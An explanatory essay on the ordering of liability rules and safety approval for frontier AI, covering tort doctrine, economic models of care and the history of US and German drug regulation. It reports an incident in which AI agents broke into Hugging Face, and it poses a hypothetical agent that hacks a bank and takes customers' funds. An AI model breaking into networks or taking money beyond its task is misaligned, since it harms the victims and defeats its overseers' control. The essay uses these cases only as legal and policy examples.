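# Liability rules and safety approval for frontier AI: which should come first?

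## Liability, approval and what it means for one to come first

Governments have two main legal ways to make companies take care with dangerous products. A *liability rule* determines who must pay compensation after harm occurs. A *safety approval* is an official decision that a product is safe enough, required before anyone may release or use it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long had both liability and safety regulation. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, lawmakers are still deciding how much of each to adopt and in what order. The order matters because the first statute can shape the second, and one can cancel the other.

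An imagined case helps to distinguish liability from approval. A company releases an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A shopkeeper tells it to make money online. The agent finds a flaw in a bank's software, gets into the network and moves $2 million out of customers' accounts. Neither the shopkeeper nor the company intended this or knew about it. The bank refunds its customers and spends another $1 million finding out what happened and fixing the flaw.

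Van der Merwe and colleagues used a very similar hypothetical in 2024, and real events have since come closer to it. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

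### What a court would ask, and what an agency would have asked

If the bank sues, the court looks back at how the loss happened. It asks whether the company owed the bank a duty to take care, whether it failed to take reasonable care, whether that failure caused the loss, and whether the law compensates that kind of loss.

On the question of care, the bank's lawyers would ask whether the company tested the agent for this sort of behaviour, what it found, and what precautions other developers take. The company would probably reply that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. California's lawyers have already countered that argument, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's answer that the case targets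 a problem faced by "every major AI lab". That would be relevant in a negligence suit, since courts look at what the rest of an industry does, but it would hardly settle the matter.

A California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) noted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, arguing that the word "rogue" draws investigators away from the design environment and management's decisions. They are right about where to look in the bank's suit, because the court has to judge what the company did before and after release, and it can do that without a theory of what the agent was trying to do.

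The bank's claim may fail because of the kind of loss it suffered. Negligence law generally protects people's bodies and property, but it protects them against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, usually where the two sides already have a special relationship. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this "economic-loss rule" might complicate recovery when someone hacks a bank and steals a customer's funds. He also considers a model that repeatedly gets into a database, damages nothing, and forces the owner to spend heavily on understanding the threat. He reads current tort law (the law of civil wrongs) as giving the owner no remedy. So the bank could prove carelessness and still fail to recover its $1 million, and perhaps the $2 million too. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, thought it plausible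 that a developer would be liable in such a case, but the later article treats the point more carefully.

An approving agency would have looked at the same agent months earlier, with no bank in view. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out what a regulator might want before release:

- an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities (here, whether it can find and exploit flaws in software)
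- an assessment of whether its developer can control it
- scrutiny by outside experts
- a rule that ties the form of release to the risk found, from unrestricted release to none at all
- a plan for reacting to new information afterwards

The agency does not have to work out who caused what, or whether a refund to customers counts as damage to property. But it has to use test results to predict a break-in that has not happened. It also reviews only what the approval requirement covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a requirement to obtain approval before public release would not have covered them. Anderljung and colleagues separate a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one partly because developers can use models internally, and thieves can steal them, before any release.

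### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the bank has to show what the company should have done differently. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took care, so the bank doesn't have to show any such failure. American courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably treat frontier AI the same way, but they say courts are quite hesitant to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that is no longer in its possession. This last point would be a problem for the bank, because it was attacked by a product the company had already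 released.

*Product liability* is the set of rules under which makers and sellers answer for harm from defective products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces how the doctrine has drifted from strict liability back towards negligence. It remains strict for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the rest of the production line. In other cases, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that a warning was inadequate. A complaint about an AI agent would nearly always concern its design, so the bank would be arguing about reasonable precautions, as it would in a negligence claim.

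Whether an AI model is a "product" is also unsettled. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts settle on "product", he argues, products liability will not cover harm from models that a company uses only internally, from stolen models, or from many of the models that developers give away. It may not help the bank either, because the bank has lost money and Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes the field as providing remedies for injuries and property damage.

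All of these rules depend on the defendant being able to pay. A company that cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause is *judgment-proof*, and the threat of a suit deters it too little. This weakness matters a good deal in the economic comparison of liability with approval.

### What counts as an approval

A rule counts as approval only if it requires the developer to get official permission before release. Several related rules do not require this, but politicians and journalists often confuse them with approval.

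In the example of the attack on the bank, a *disclosure duty* would require the company to publish or report that its agent is good at breaking into networks, but the company could then release the agent the same afternoon. Under an *evaluation*, somebody else finds this out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, evaluates advanced AI models. However thorough such testing is, it is still an evaluation as long as the developer is free to go ahead after a bad result. Under *self-certification*, there is a standard to meet, but the company itself declares that it has met it. A regulator with power to fine companies that break safety rules still acts after the fact, and Anderljung and colleagues use this difference to distinguish enforcement by a supervisory authority from licensing.

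A *power to recall* comes closest, because it lets officials take a product away, but they can use it only after release, which is too late for some AI models. A model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has a copy can run it, so a recall order can't retrieve copies that have already spread. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

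### Three meanings of "first"

People who say that liability should come before approval, or the reverse, may mean that the legislature should *enact* one first, that one should be *in force* first, or that one should be *legally superior*, so that it cancels the other where they conflict. The first two can differ because the *commencement* of a provision (the date it starts to bind) often falls long after the vote. When one does cancel the other, it is usually approval that cancels liability, because a statute can bar lawsuits over an approved product, whereas an award of damages does not revoke an approval.

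The three differ in this invented example. In March 2027 a legislature passes a Liability Act, which makes developers strictly liable for break-ins by their models, including the financial losses. To give insurers time to prepare, the Act applies only to harm that occurs from January 2030. In June 2028 the same legislature passes an Approval Act, which takes effect in January 2029. The Approval Act contains a *savings clause*, a provision stating that a safety statute leaves existing rights to sue in place.

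Liability came first by date of enactment. Approval came first by commencement. Neither is superior, because of the savings clause.

If the break-in happens in July 2029, the agent needed approval, but the bank must still prove carelessness under the old law and overcome the economic-loss rule. If it happens in July 2030, the bank can rely on the Liability Act. Replacing the savings clause with one that bars all suits over approved models would leave the bank with no claim on either date if the agent had been approved, even though the Liability Act would still be the older statute.

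Approval statutes often include a *grandfathering* clause, which exempts products already on the market from the new requirement, and this can change the result again. If the Approval Act has such a clause and the company released its agent in 2028, no agency will have examined the agent. The bar on suits over approved models would not protect the company either, unless the drafters had extended it to exempt models.

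### The starting position is ordinary tort law

Both liability rules and safety approval would build on existing law. Tort law imposes a general duty of care by default, and it applies to new technologies before any legislature has addressed them. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise note that developers already have considerable exposure to liability if they carelessly cause physical harm or property damage.

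The Hugging Face litigation shows that plaintiffs can sue under general law without waiting for a liability statute about AI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, Lotz reported, alleging among other things that the company had violated the state's data access and fraud statutes. The Attorney General's complaint relies on the same competition law and the state's nuisance provisions. But the law group wants an injunction, and the state wants abatement, an injunction and civil penalties, so these suits are poor evidence that a victim like the bank could recover its money.

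"Liability first" must then mean *new or clarified* liability rules, since the old ones already apply. One candidate is strict liability for certain harms. Ramakrishnan proposes two smaller changes, which he would leave to the courts, though a legislature could also make them. The first would require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. That would let the bank claim its financial loss. The second would let a case go to a jury on proof that the agent plainly malfunctioned, without further evidence of what the company did wrong. This matters because many of the experts who could explain the company's methods to a jury have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on their goodwill.

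"Approval first", likewise, means approval on top of negligence law, unless the statute removes the right to sue. The value of negligence law here is open to dispute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because the standard of care is hard to state, and that developers disclaim liability in their contracts with users. Those disclaimers do not bind the bank, which signed nothing, and a developer owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. The bank would still have difficulty stating the standard of care, but an approval regime would make this easier by putting a standard in writing.

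### What an approval does to a later lawsuit

Suppose the company did obtain approval for its agent, and the bank then sues for negligence. How much the approval affects the suit can vary widely.

| Effect of the approval | What happens to the bank's suit |
| --- | --- |
| No effect | The court decides whether the company took care as if no agency had looked. |
| Evidence of care | The company shows the approval to the jury, which may still find it careless. |
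| Presumption of care | The court assumes that the company took care until the bank produces evidence strong enough to rebut this. |
| Full defence | The company wins if it proves that it met the regulator's requirements. |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state-law claim, and the bank loses even if the company was careless. |

American courts start from the second row. By default, van der Merwe and colleagues explain, compliance with regulation is evidence of reasonable care, and courts typically treat it as necessary but not sufficient. If a company broke a safety statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court will often treat the breach as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. An approval regime with no clause about lawsuits therefore gives both plaintiffs and defendants evidence they can use in court.

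A plaintiff in negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption of care in the third row changes little unless the statute also requires something extra to rebut it, such as proof that the company hid test results from the agency.

A *compliance defence* is any rule under which meeting the regulator's requirements defeats or weakens a claim for damages. A partial defence might spare the company punitive damages but leave it liable for the bank's actual loss. A *safe harbour* protects firms from suit if they meet stated conditions, which need not include approval; a legislature could offer one to companies that pass a private audit. Under *preemption*, Congress overrides state law. A state can repeal a compliance defence that it wrote into its own law, but only Congress can restore a state law that Congress has preempted.

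The middle rows of the table also depend on which liability rule applies. Evidence or a presumption of care can help a company only where liability depends on whether it took care, as in negligence and most disputes over product design. Under true strict liability, care is irrelevant. A legislature that makes developers strictly liable but doesn't change the default rule on compliance therefore moves its approvals to the first row, even if it doesn't intend to.

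## How liability and approval each change what a developer does

Liability is an expensive way to compensate people. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard Law School economist Shavell (2008) cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, legal costs and the litigants' time use up another dollar or more. Because insurance could compensate people for much less, he concludes that liability must be justified largely by the incentives it creates to reduce risk before an accident happens. Approval also changes what developers do beforehand, but it does so by requiring them to meet a condition rather than by making them pay for harm.

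### Shavell's four determinants

The standard comparison comes from Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He identifies four things that determine which works better:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or the public authority
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm
- whether it might escape suit
- what each system costs to run

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works well when the company knows more about the risk than an agency does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in a backyard. No agency could know much about the chance of the tree hitting a neighbour's garage. But judging medical and ecological risks may take expertise that an agency is more likely to have. Frontier AI resembles both cases, because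 a developer knows its own model best, but an agency that tests every developer's models could notice dangers that no single company would see.

Approval works even when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would never be sued, because the agency acts before any harm occurs. A company may escape suit because nobody can trace the harm to its source, because the harm appears many years later, or because it is spread so thinly that no victim finds suing worthwhile. But liability costs less to run, because courts get involved only after harm, while an agency has to review every release, including the harmless ones.

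Shavell thinks society has roughly followed this division, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to tort law and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. He warns against reading too much into this match, since interest groups also shape these choices.

### A harm larger than the developer

How much a developer's ability to pay matters depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.2%. Expected harm, which is probability times size, would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. The precaution would save society $4 billion for $2 billion, so the developer ought to take it.

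Now suppose the developer is strictly liable and has $50 billion in assets. It can't lose more than that, however large the judgment against it.

| Who bears the loss | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Developer with $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Developer with $250 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |

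The developer would be spending $2 billion to save $0.4 billion, so it skips the precaution. This is the judgment-proof problem, and raising damages would not help, because the developer already can't pay what it would owe. The precaution cuts the chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the developer would lose at least $250 billion in a disaster, assuming it would certainly have to pay. If it had an even chance of escaping liability, it would need to have at least $500 billion to lose.

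Insurance could make up the difference, but only if the premium depends on the precaution. Suppose the developer buys $200 billion of cover at a fair price, on top of its own $50 billion. The premium is $2 billion without the precaution and $0.4 billion with it. Taking the precaution then saves $1.6 billion in premium and $0.4 billion in expected losses to the developer's own assets, just enough to pay for it. An insurer that can't observe the precaution can't set the premium this way, and Shavell notes that full cover would then create severe moral hazard, meaning the developer would have little reason to be careful.

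The developer would buy this policy only if a legislature required it. With neither the policy nor the precaution, it expects to lose $0.5 billion. With both, it would expect to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to protect other people from losses it could never have compensated them for.

A developer that the stock market values at $1.75 trillion could pay $500 billion in damages if it kept that value after the disaster. It would then face the full expected harm and take the precaution. But its market value reflects what investors expect it to earn in future, and a disaster on this scale would probably destroy much of that value as customers left and governments intervened. If nine-tenths of it disappeared, victims could recover at most $175 billion, about a third of their losses.

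This would be terrible for the victims, but the developer would still have reason to be careful, because its shareholders would lose the other $1.575 trillion as well. Cutting the chance of losing the full $1.75 trillion by 0.8 percentage points is worth $14 billion to them, and $12.6 billion of that does not depend on damages. So a very valuable developer has good reason to take this precaution even if no court would ever make it pay. The amount its owners can lose depends on what the developer was worth before the disaster, even though victims can recover only from what it is worth afterwards. The smaller developer's owners can lose at most $50 billion in total.

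This reasoning assumes that investors would blame the right company and that its managers care about losing the company. It also fails for even larger harms. If the possible harm were $10 trillion and the precaution cost $20 billion, the precaution would save society $80 billion but the shareholders at most $14 billion, so the $1.75 trillion developer would skip it for the same reason as the smaller one.

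An agency could demand the precaution from any of these developers without looking at their balance sheets, but it would have to judge the risk correctly. If the real chance of disaster was 0.1% and the precaution cut it to 0.02%, expected harm would fall by $0.4 billion, and requiring the precaution would waste $1.6 billion on every release. A solvent developer that knew its true risk and expected to pay for any harm would skip the precaution.

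### A harm the developer can afford

Another release might have a 10% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. A precaution costing $0.1 billion would cut the chance to 2%, reducing expected harm from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion. A developer with $50 billion could pay for the harm in full, but it might not have to. If it is sure to pay, the precaution cuts its expected damages by $0.4 billion. If victims succeed in only a quarter of cases, the precaution cuts them by $0.1 billion and the developer breaks even. If victims succeed more often than that, liability gives the developer enough reason to take the precaution, and requiring approval to secure it would add cost and delay without changing what the developer does.

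Whether the chance exceeds 25% depends on who suffers the harm and what kind of harm it is. Ten banks that lose $500 million each have strong reason to sue, but fifty million people who lose $100 each mostly don't, unless the law lets them combine their claims. Where the economic-loss rule bars recovery, as it might for the hacked bank in the earlier example, the chance could be close to zero even if a single victim has the money and motivation to sue.

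A legislature could raise damages to make up for the suits a developer escapes. If the probability of having to pay is *q*, Shavell explains, damages of 1/*q* times the harm restore the right incentive. With a 20% chance of paying, a $5 billion harm would call for damages of $25 billion, which this developer could still afford. With a 10% chance, the damages would be $50 billion, everything the developer has. Below 10%, the developer couldn't pay the required damages in full, so the judgment-proof problem limits this remedy too.

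These thresholds are for strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if harm occurs anyway, so it gains more from the precaution. The $250 billion threshold falls to $200 billion and the 25% threshold to 20%, provided the court can tell which precaution was reasonable and whether the developer took it. But a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has no reason to release fewer risky models. Shavell notes that the same problem affects anything that is hard to build into a standard of care, such as research and development.

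### When liability and approval complement each other

Many activities involve a mix of such risks, and the authorities may not know which risks each company poses. Shavell's model of joint use addresses this problem. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident causing harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a company that has assets *y* and would be sued for the harm with probability *q* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*). It therefore takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*.

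The regulator in this model can compel care, but it knows only how *h* is distributed across companies, not each company's *h*. It therefore has to set one standard for all of them, and the best it can do alone is to require the level of care that suits the average risk. Safer companies then take too much care, and more dangerous ones take too little.

A company that faces both liability and a safety standard takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The more dangerous companies take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower it and stop burdening the safer ones.

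Shavell illustrates this with potential harms spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. A regulator acting alone should require a company to spend $86.12 on care. He then varies the companies' assets and their chance of being sued.

| Assets and chance of suit | Better of the two used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
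| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, using both liability and approval works better than using either alone. In the last row, the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that no company does more than the standard requires, so adding liability achieves nothing.

The result assumes that the regulator can't tell companies apart. An agency that approves frontier models one at a time could learn something about each model's risk and vary its demands. The better it did this, the less liability would add. Shavell also assumes at first that companies know their own risk, but in an extension the regulator knows something about the danger that they don't. If companies underestimate the danger, they take too little care even when they have enough money to pay damages, and regulation becomes more valuable.

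Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also find that liability and regulation can be complements, but for a different reason. In their model, companies can always pay damages and are always sued for harm, but they cannot be sure how much care a court will consider reasonable.

Uncertainty about the legal standard can lead a company to take too little care or too much. The company may escape liability after being careless, which weakens its incentive to be careful. But it may also lose in court after being careful, and each extra safeguard makes that less likely, so it has a reason to add too many. Kolstad and colleagues prove that great uncertainty leads to too little care and slight uncertainty to too much.

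Both effects can arise with the $5 billion harm. Suppose the precaution that cuts the risk from 10% to 2% cost $300 million instead of $100 million. It would still be worth taking, since it reduces expected harm by $400 million. But suppose the law is so vague that the developer puts its chance of losing in court at 50% without the precaution and 45% with it. Its expected damages then fall from $250 million to $45 million, and because that saving of $205 million is less than the precaution costs, the developer doesn't take it.

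Now suppose a further safeguard costs $60 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. It's wasteful because it saves only $50 million of expected harm. But a developer will still buy it if it expects the safeguard to cut its chance of losing in court from 80% to 10%, because its expected damages would fall from $80 million to $5 million.

A minimum safety standard makes companies take more care, which helps where liability alone produces too little care and makes matters worse where it already produces too much. Kolstad and colleagues also find that the minimum should generally be set below the ideal level of care, because companies will exceed it. Once the standard exists, a company knows that no court will accept less care than the standard requires and that a court might demand more.

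They warn that these results depend on exactly how the standard changes the company's beliefs about courts, for which they chose the simplest assumption. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) comment on the published article in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. They treat the article's central claim as a conjecture and try to complete the argument.

The model also assumes that courts can demand more than the regulator did. If a statute made compliance a full defence, a developer would gain nothing in court by exceeding the minimum, and the agency would have to set the minimum at the ideal level. Shavell's model makes the same assumption, because in it the threat of suit makes the more dangerous companies exceed the standard.

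For frontier AI, the "too little care" case currently looks more likely. Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering as a new technology with a very uncertain legal standard, and there is similarly no settled account of reasonable care in releasing an AI agent. A minimum standard is therefore most useful early on. As court decisions reduce the uncertainty, the same minimum could start to produce excessive care.

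Another reason to use both liability and regulation is that some victims, such as those killed or seriously injured, can never be fully compensated. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when this is true and potential victims can change their exposure to the risk, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

Mistakes by courts can also be a reason to limit liability. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) worry that unpredictable litigation discourages companies from doing valuable things. They argue that where society gains more from an activity than the company does, a regulator should set safety standards in advance, and compliance should reduce penalties or sometimes rule out liability altogether. Kolstad and colleagues instead hold the amount of activity fixed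 and study how carefully companies carry it out. The case for a compliance defence therefore depends partly on whether the bigger danger is that developers release models carelessly or that they never release useful ones.

### The cost of waiting

Approval takes time, which delays the benefits of a new model. Suppose society gains $1 billion for each month that the model is available, and that rivals will make it obsolete on a fixed date, so each month of review loses $1 billion. For the $500 billion harm and the $50 billion developer, approval secures a precaution with a net value of $2 billion, so a review longer than two months costs more than it gains. For the $5 billion harm, the precaution's net value is $0.3 billion, or about nine days of availability. Where liability already induces that precaution, approval adds no benefit to offset the delay.

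In other industries the process takes years. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) reports that getting from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States takes an average of twelve years for drugs and three to seven years for medical devices. These figures include testing that a careful company would do anyway, so they overstate the delay from the approval requirement itself.

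An agency also takes time to build. Say it takes three years, and that developers with $50 billion in assets together make four releases a year, each with the 1% risk of a $500 billion harm. The chance of at least one disaster in that time is about 11%. The precaution would cut it to about 2%, but a liability statute wouldn't get these developers to take it. The statute could get them to guard against the $5 billion harm, if it raised their chance of having to pay from below 25% to above it. Society would then gain $0.3 billion on each release, or $3.6 billion over the three years.

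The time needed to build an approval agency is a reason to have liability rules in force in the meantime, but mainly for harms that developers can pay for. For larger harms, it is a reason to start building the agency sooner, because each year of delay in enacting the approval statute adds a year without safety approval.

### Learning before and after release

In the calculations so far, the risk is a known number. In practice, developers and officials learn about the risk from testing and then from use, and the legal rules affect how much they learn.

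A developer may prefer not to know how harmful its product is. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can divert resources from building a product to investigating its harms, which lowers its chance of success. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market, and it can fine the company only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is modest, an efficient regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so uncovering the harm only exposes the company to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products and sets fines so high that a company that has revealed the harm makes no profit either. In both cases, the company has no reason to investigate.

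Approval before release could change this, because an agency can block a product until the company supplies the evidence. Figueroa and colleagues assume that an agency cannot do this. Their argument also depends on fines that leave the company nothing to gain from proving how harmful its product is. They cite Shavell's earlier result that strict liability does motivate companies to acquire information if they can get conclusive evidence at a fixed cost.

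In a winner-takes-all contest, each company investigates less than a monopolist would, because investigating weakens its position. But the total amount of investigation may still be higher than under a monopoly, because several companies are doing it.

Learning after release is most useful when mistakes are easy to reverse. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become known only after they begin. It analyzes when a regulator should commit not to reconsider its decision. Publishing a model's weights is close to an extreme case, because no recall can undo it.

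Henry and colleagues (2022) give the fullest treatment of learning both before and after release. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before release, the company pays for tests whose results are public. It gives up if the evidence becomes discouraging enough and releases the product if it becomes encouraging enough. After release, evidence keeps arriving for free, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market. The law has to influence when the company abandons testing, when it releases the product and when it withdraws it.

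Without regulation, the company in this model releases its product at once and never withdraws it, because it earns the same income whether the product is good or bad. Liability is strict, and the company is charged for each unit of time that a bad product is on sale. If the company captures all the benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one leads it to make the right decision at every stage.

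Usually the company doesn't capture all the benefit of its product, and then full liability is too harsh. Suppose the company earns $1 billion a month whether the product is good or bad, while society as a whole (including the company) gains $2 billion a month from a good product and loses $2 billion a month from a bad one. Everyone else then loses $3 billion a month from a bad product. If the company has to pay for that harm, it loses $2 billion a month when the product is bad and gains only $1 billion when it is good. It will therefore withdraw products too early and give up too soon on testing ones that might have been good.

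A charge of $2 billion a month would leave the developer with a loss of $1 billion against a gain of $1 billion. That is the same ratio as society's, so the developer would withdraw at the right moment. But its stakes would be only half of society's while it bore the whole cost of testing, so it would still test too little and release too early. In this model, the best level of liability is always less than full compensation when the public shares in the benefits.

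An agency with power over both approval and withdrawal can decide whether a product is released or withdrawn, but the company still decides how long to keep testing. If the public benefit beyond the company's own income is small, the company keeps testing unpromising products for too long, because it doesn't bear the harm if a bad one gets through. Liability discourages this excess testing, so the best policy combines it with the agency's powers. If the public benefit is large, the company tests too little even without liability. Henry and colleagues conclude that in this case the law should bar liability suits altogether and the agency should be lenient about both approval and withdrawal.

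Someone who expects enormous public benefits from frontier AI could cite this to argue for approval plus preemption, but the model leaves out most of what worried Shavell. It assumes that the company can always pay damages, that the regulator competently pursues the public interest, and that withdrawing the product stops the harm. According to the paper, in a variant where the harm comes in one event, liability would not induce the company to withdraw the product afterwards, so the regulator would have to force it to. And if the company's income depended on whether its product was good, market pressure would provide some of the discipline that comes only from the law in the model.

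Their case for barring suits also depends on the agency already controlling release and withdrawal. If a legislature barred suits before such an agency was working, the company would behave as it does when unregulated, releasing at once and never withdrawing.

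## Medicines: approval added after disasters, with lawsuits left in place

The US Congress introduced drug approval in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. Both times, people injured by a drug could already sue its maker under state law.

The Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited drug companies from making or shipping adulterated or misbranded drugs, but it required no review before sale. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that the act supplemented the protection consumers already had from state regulation and common-law liability, which judges had developed case by case.

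### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 act

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had safely taken as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the death toll at 105.

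A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The victims' families therefore had a good argument that the company was careless. According to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, Massengill paid more than half a million dollars in claims, or roughly $5,000 for each death. Its owner denied responsibility and said that nobody could have foreseen the results.

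So the company didn't take a cheap precaution even though it faced liability. Ballentine's account suggests that nobody there suspected a problem, and Shavell found regulation more valuable in such cases.

The government could do little before the deaths and only slightly more after them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors to finding the elixir. With help from state and local officials, they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons that the company had made and distributed. Patients had drunk most of the rest. The FDA could seize the drug only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal. EBSCO reports that the owner pleaded guilty to 174 counts of adulteration and misbranding, but no law had required the company to test the drug.

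A bill to replace the 1906 act had been stuck in Congress for years. FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with getting the bill passed and reshaping its drug provisions. The first version, introduced in 1933, would have given injured consumers a federal right to damages. Witnesses objected that consumers could already sue under state law, and the final act did not include that right.

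The 1938 act required a company to send the FDA its safety reports and proposed label before selling a new drug. The FDA could reject the application if it found the drug unsafe, but the company could start selling if the agency didn't act within 60 days. This approval was weak because an overworked agency could let a dangerous drug through by doing nothing. The act left patients free to sue over drugs that had been through the process.

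### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that caused birth defects when pregnant women took it. US regulators never cleared it for sale, and Ballentine credits the 1938 act with sparing the country a disaster like Germany's. But the foreign cases helped push another pending bill through Congress.

Until 1962, the FDA had to prove that a drug was harmful to keep it off the market. Amendments that year required the company to show that its drug was safe and to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked. They also included a savings clause, under which the federal statute would override state law only where there was a "direct and positive conflict", and lawsuits continued as before.

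Only ordinary tort law came before drug approval in the United States, and some of the stricter liability rules came after it. New Hampshire, for example, adopted strict product liability in 1969, according to a decision that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013). American drug law is therefore closer to an example of approval first than of enacting new liability rules first.

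### West Germany enacted both together

West Germany had no approval system to keep thalidomide off the market. According to BfArM's *History*, the German drug regulator's account of its origins, the pill went on sale in 1957 and was withdrawn four years later. At the time, companies only had to register their drugs. The Korean legal scholar 전 (Jeon) explains that West Germany's 1961 Medicines Act contained no special rule on compensation, so injured patients had to prove fault under general law.

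Compensation for the thalidomide victims took years to arrange. They received money under an April 1970 settlement, and a December 1971 statute set up a foundation to take over the payments. The Federal Constitutional Court was still ruling on that arrangement in July 1976.

In August 1976, the West German parliament reformed the Medicines Act to deal with both problems. The new rules, which took effect in 1978, required companies to get a licence before selling a drug, made them strictly liable for certain injuries, and required them to hold insurance or a bank guarantee so that they could pay.

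The liability rule covers medicines for human use that kill someone or substantially damage a person's health. According to the English text in *Liability for damages caused by medicinal products*, it applies both to medicines that need authorisation and to those that an ordinance exempts. A company therefore can't use its licence as a defence, and patients who take an exempt drug don't lose their claim. The company is liable only if the drug, when used properly, has harmful effects beyond what medical science considers tolerable, or if its labelling or instructions were inadequate. Patients can also bring ordinary fault-based claims.

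The compulsory cover only partly addresses the judgment-proof problem because the act also caps damages. Strict liability still requires proof that the drug caused the injury. In the thalidomide litigation, a German court accepted a strong statistical correlation as sufficient proof.

The German reform is the clearest case in medicine of a legislature designing liability and approval to fit together. But it came 15 years after thalidomide left the market, whereas Congress, which had a bill pending and left liability alone, acted in about one year. The comparison doesn't prove combining the two caused the delay. European directives of 1965 and 1975 on trade in medicines also influenced the German reform, according to Jeon. Still, a government that waits to settle both questions together may leave people without either protection in the meantime.

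### How approval came to affect American lawsuits

The American statutes said much less about how approval and lawsuits should fit together, and courts had to work it out decades later. The important Supreme Court decisions were *Wyeth v. Levine*, *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), *Mutual v. Bartlett* and *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). They concerned *impossibility preemption*, which arises when a company can't obey both state and federal law. The result mostly depended on whether the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

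| Case | Could the company strengthen the warning by itself? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyeth (brand-name drug) | Yes | The patient kept her award |
| PLIVA (generic drug) | No | Federal law barred the suits |
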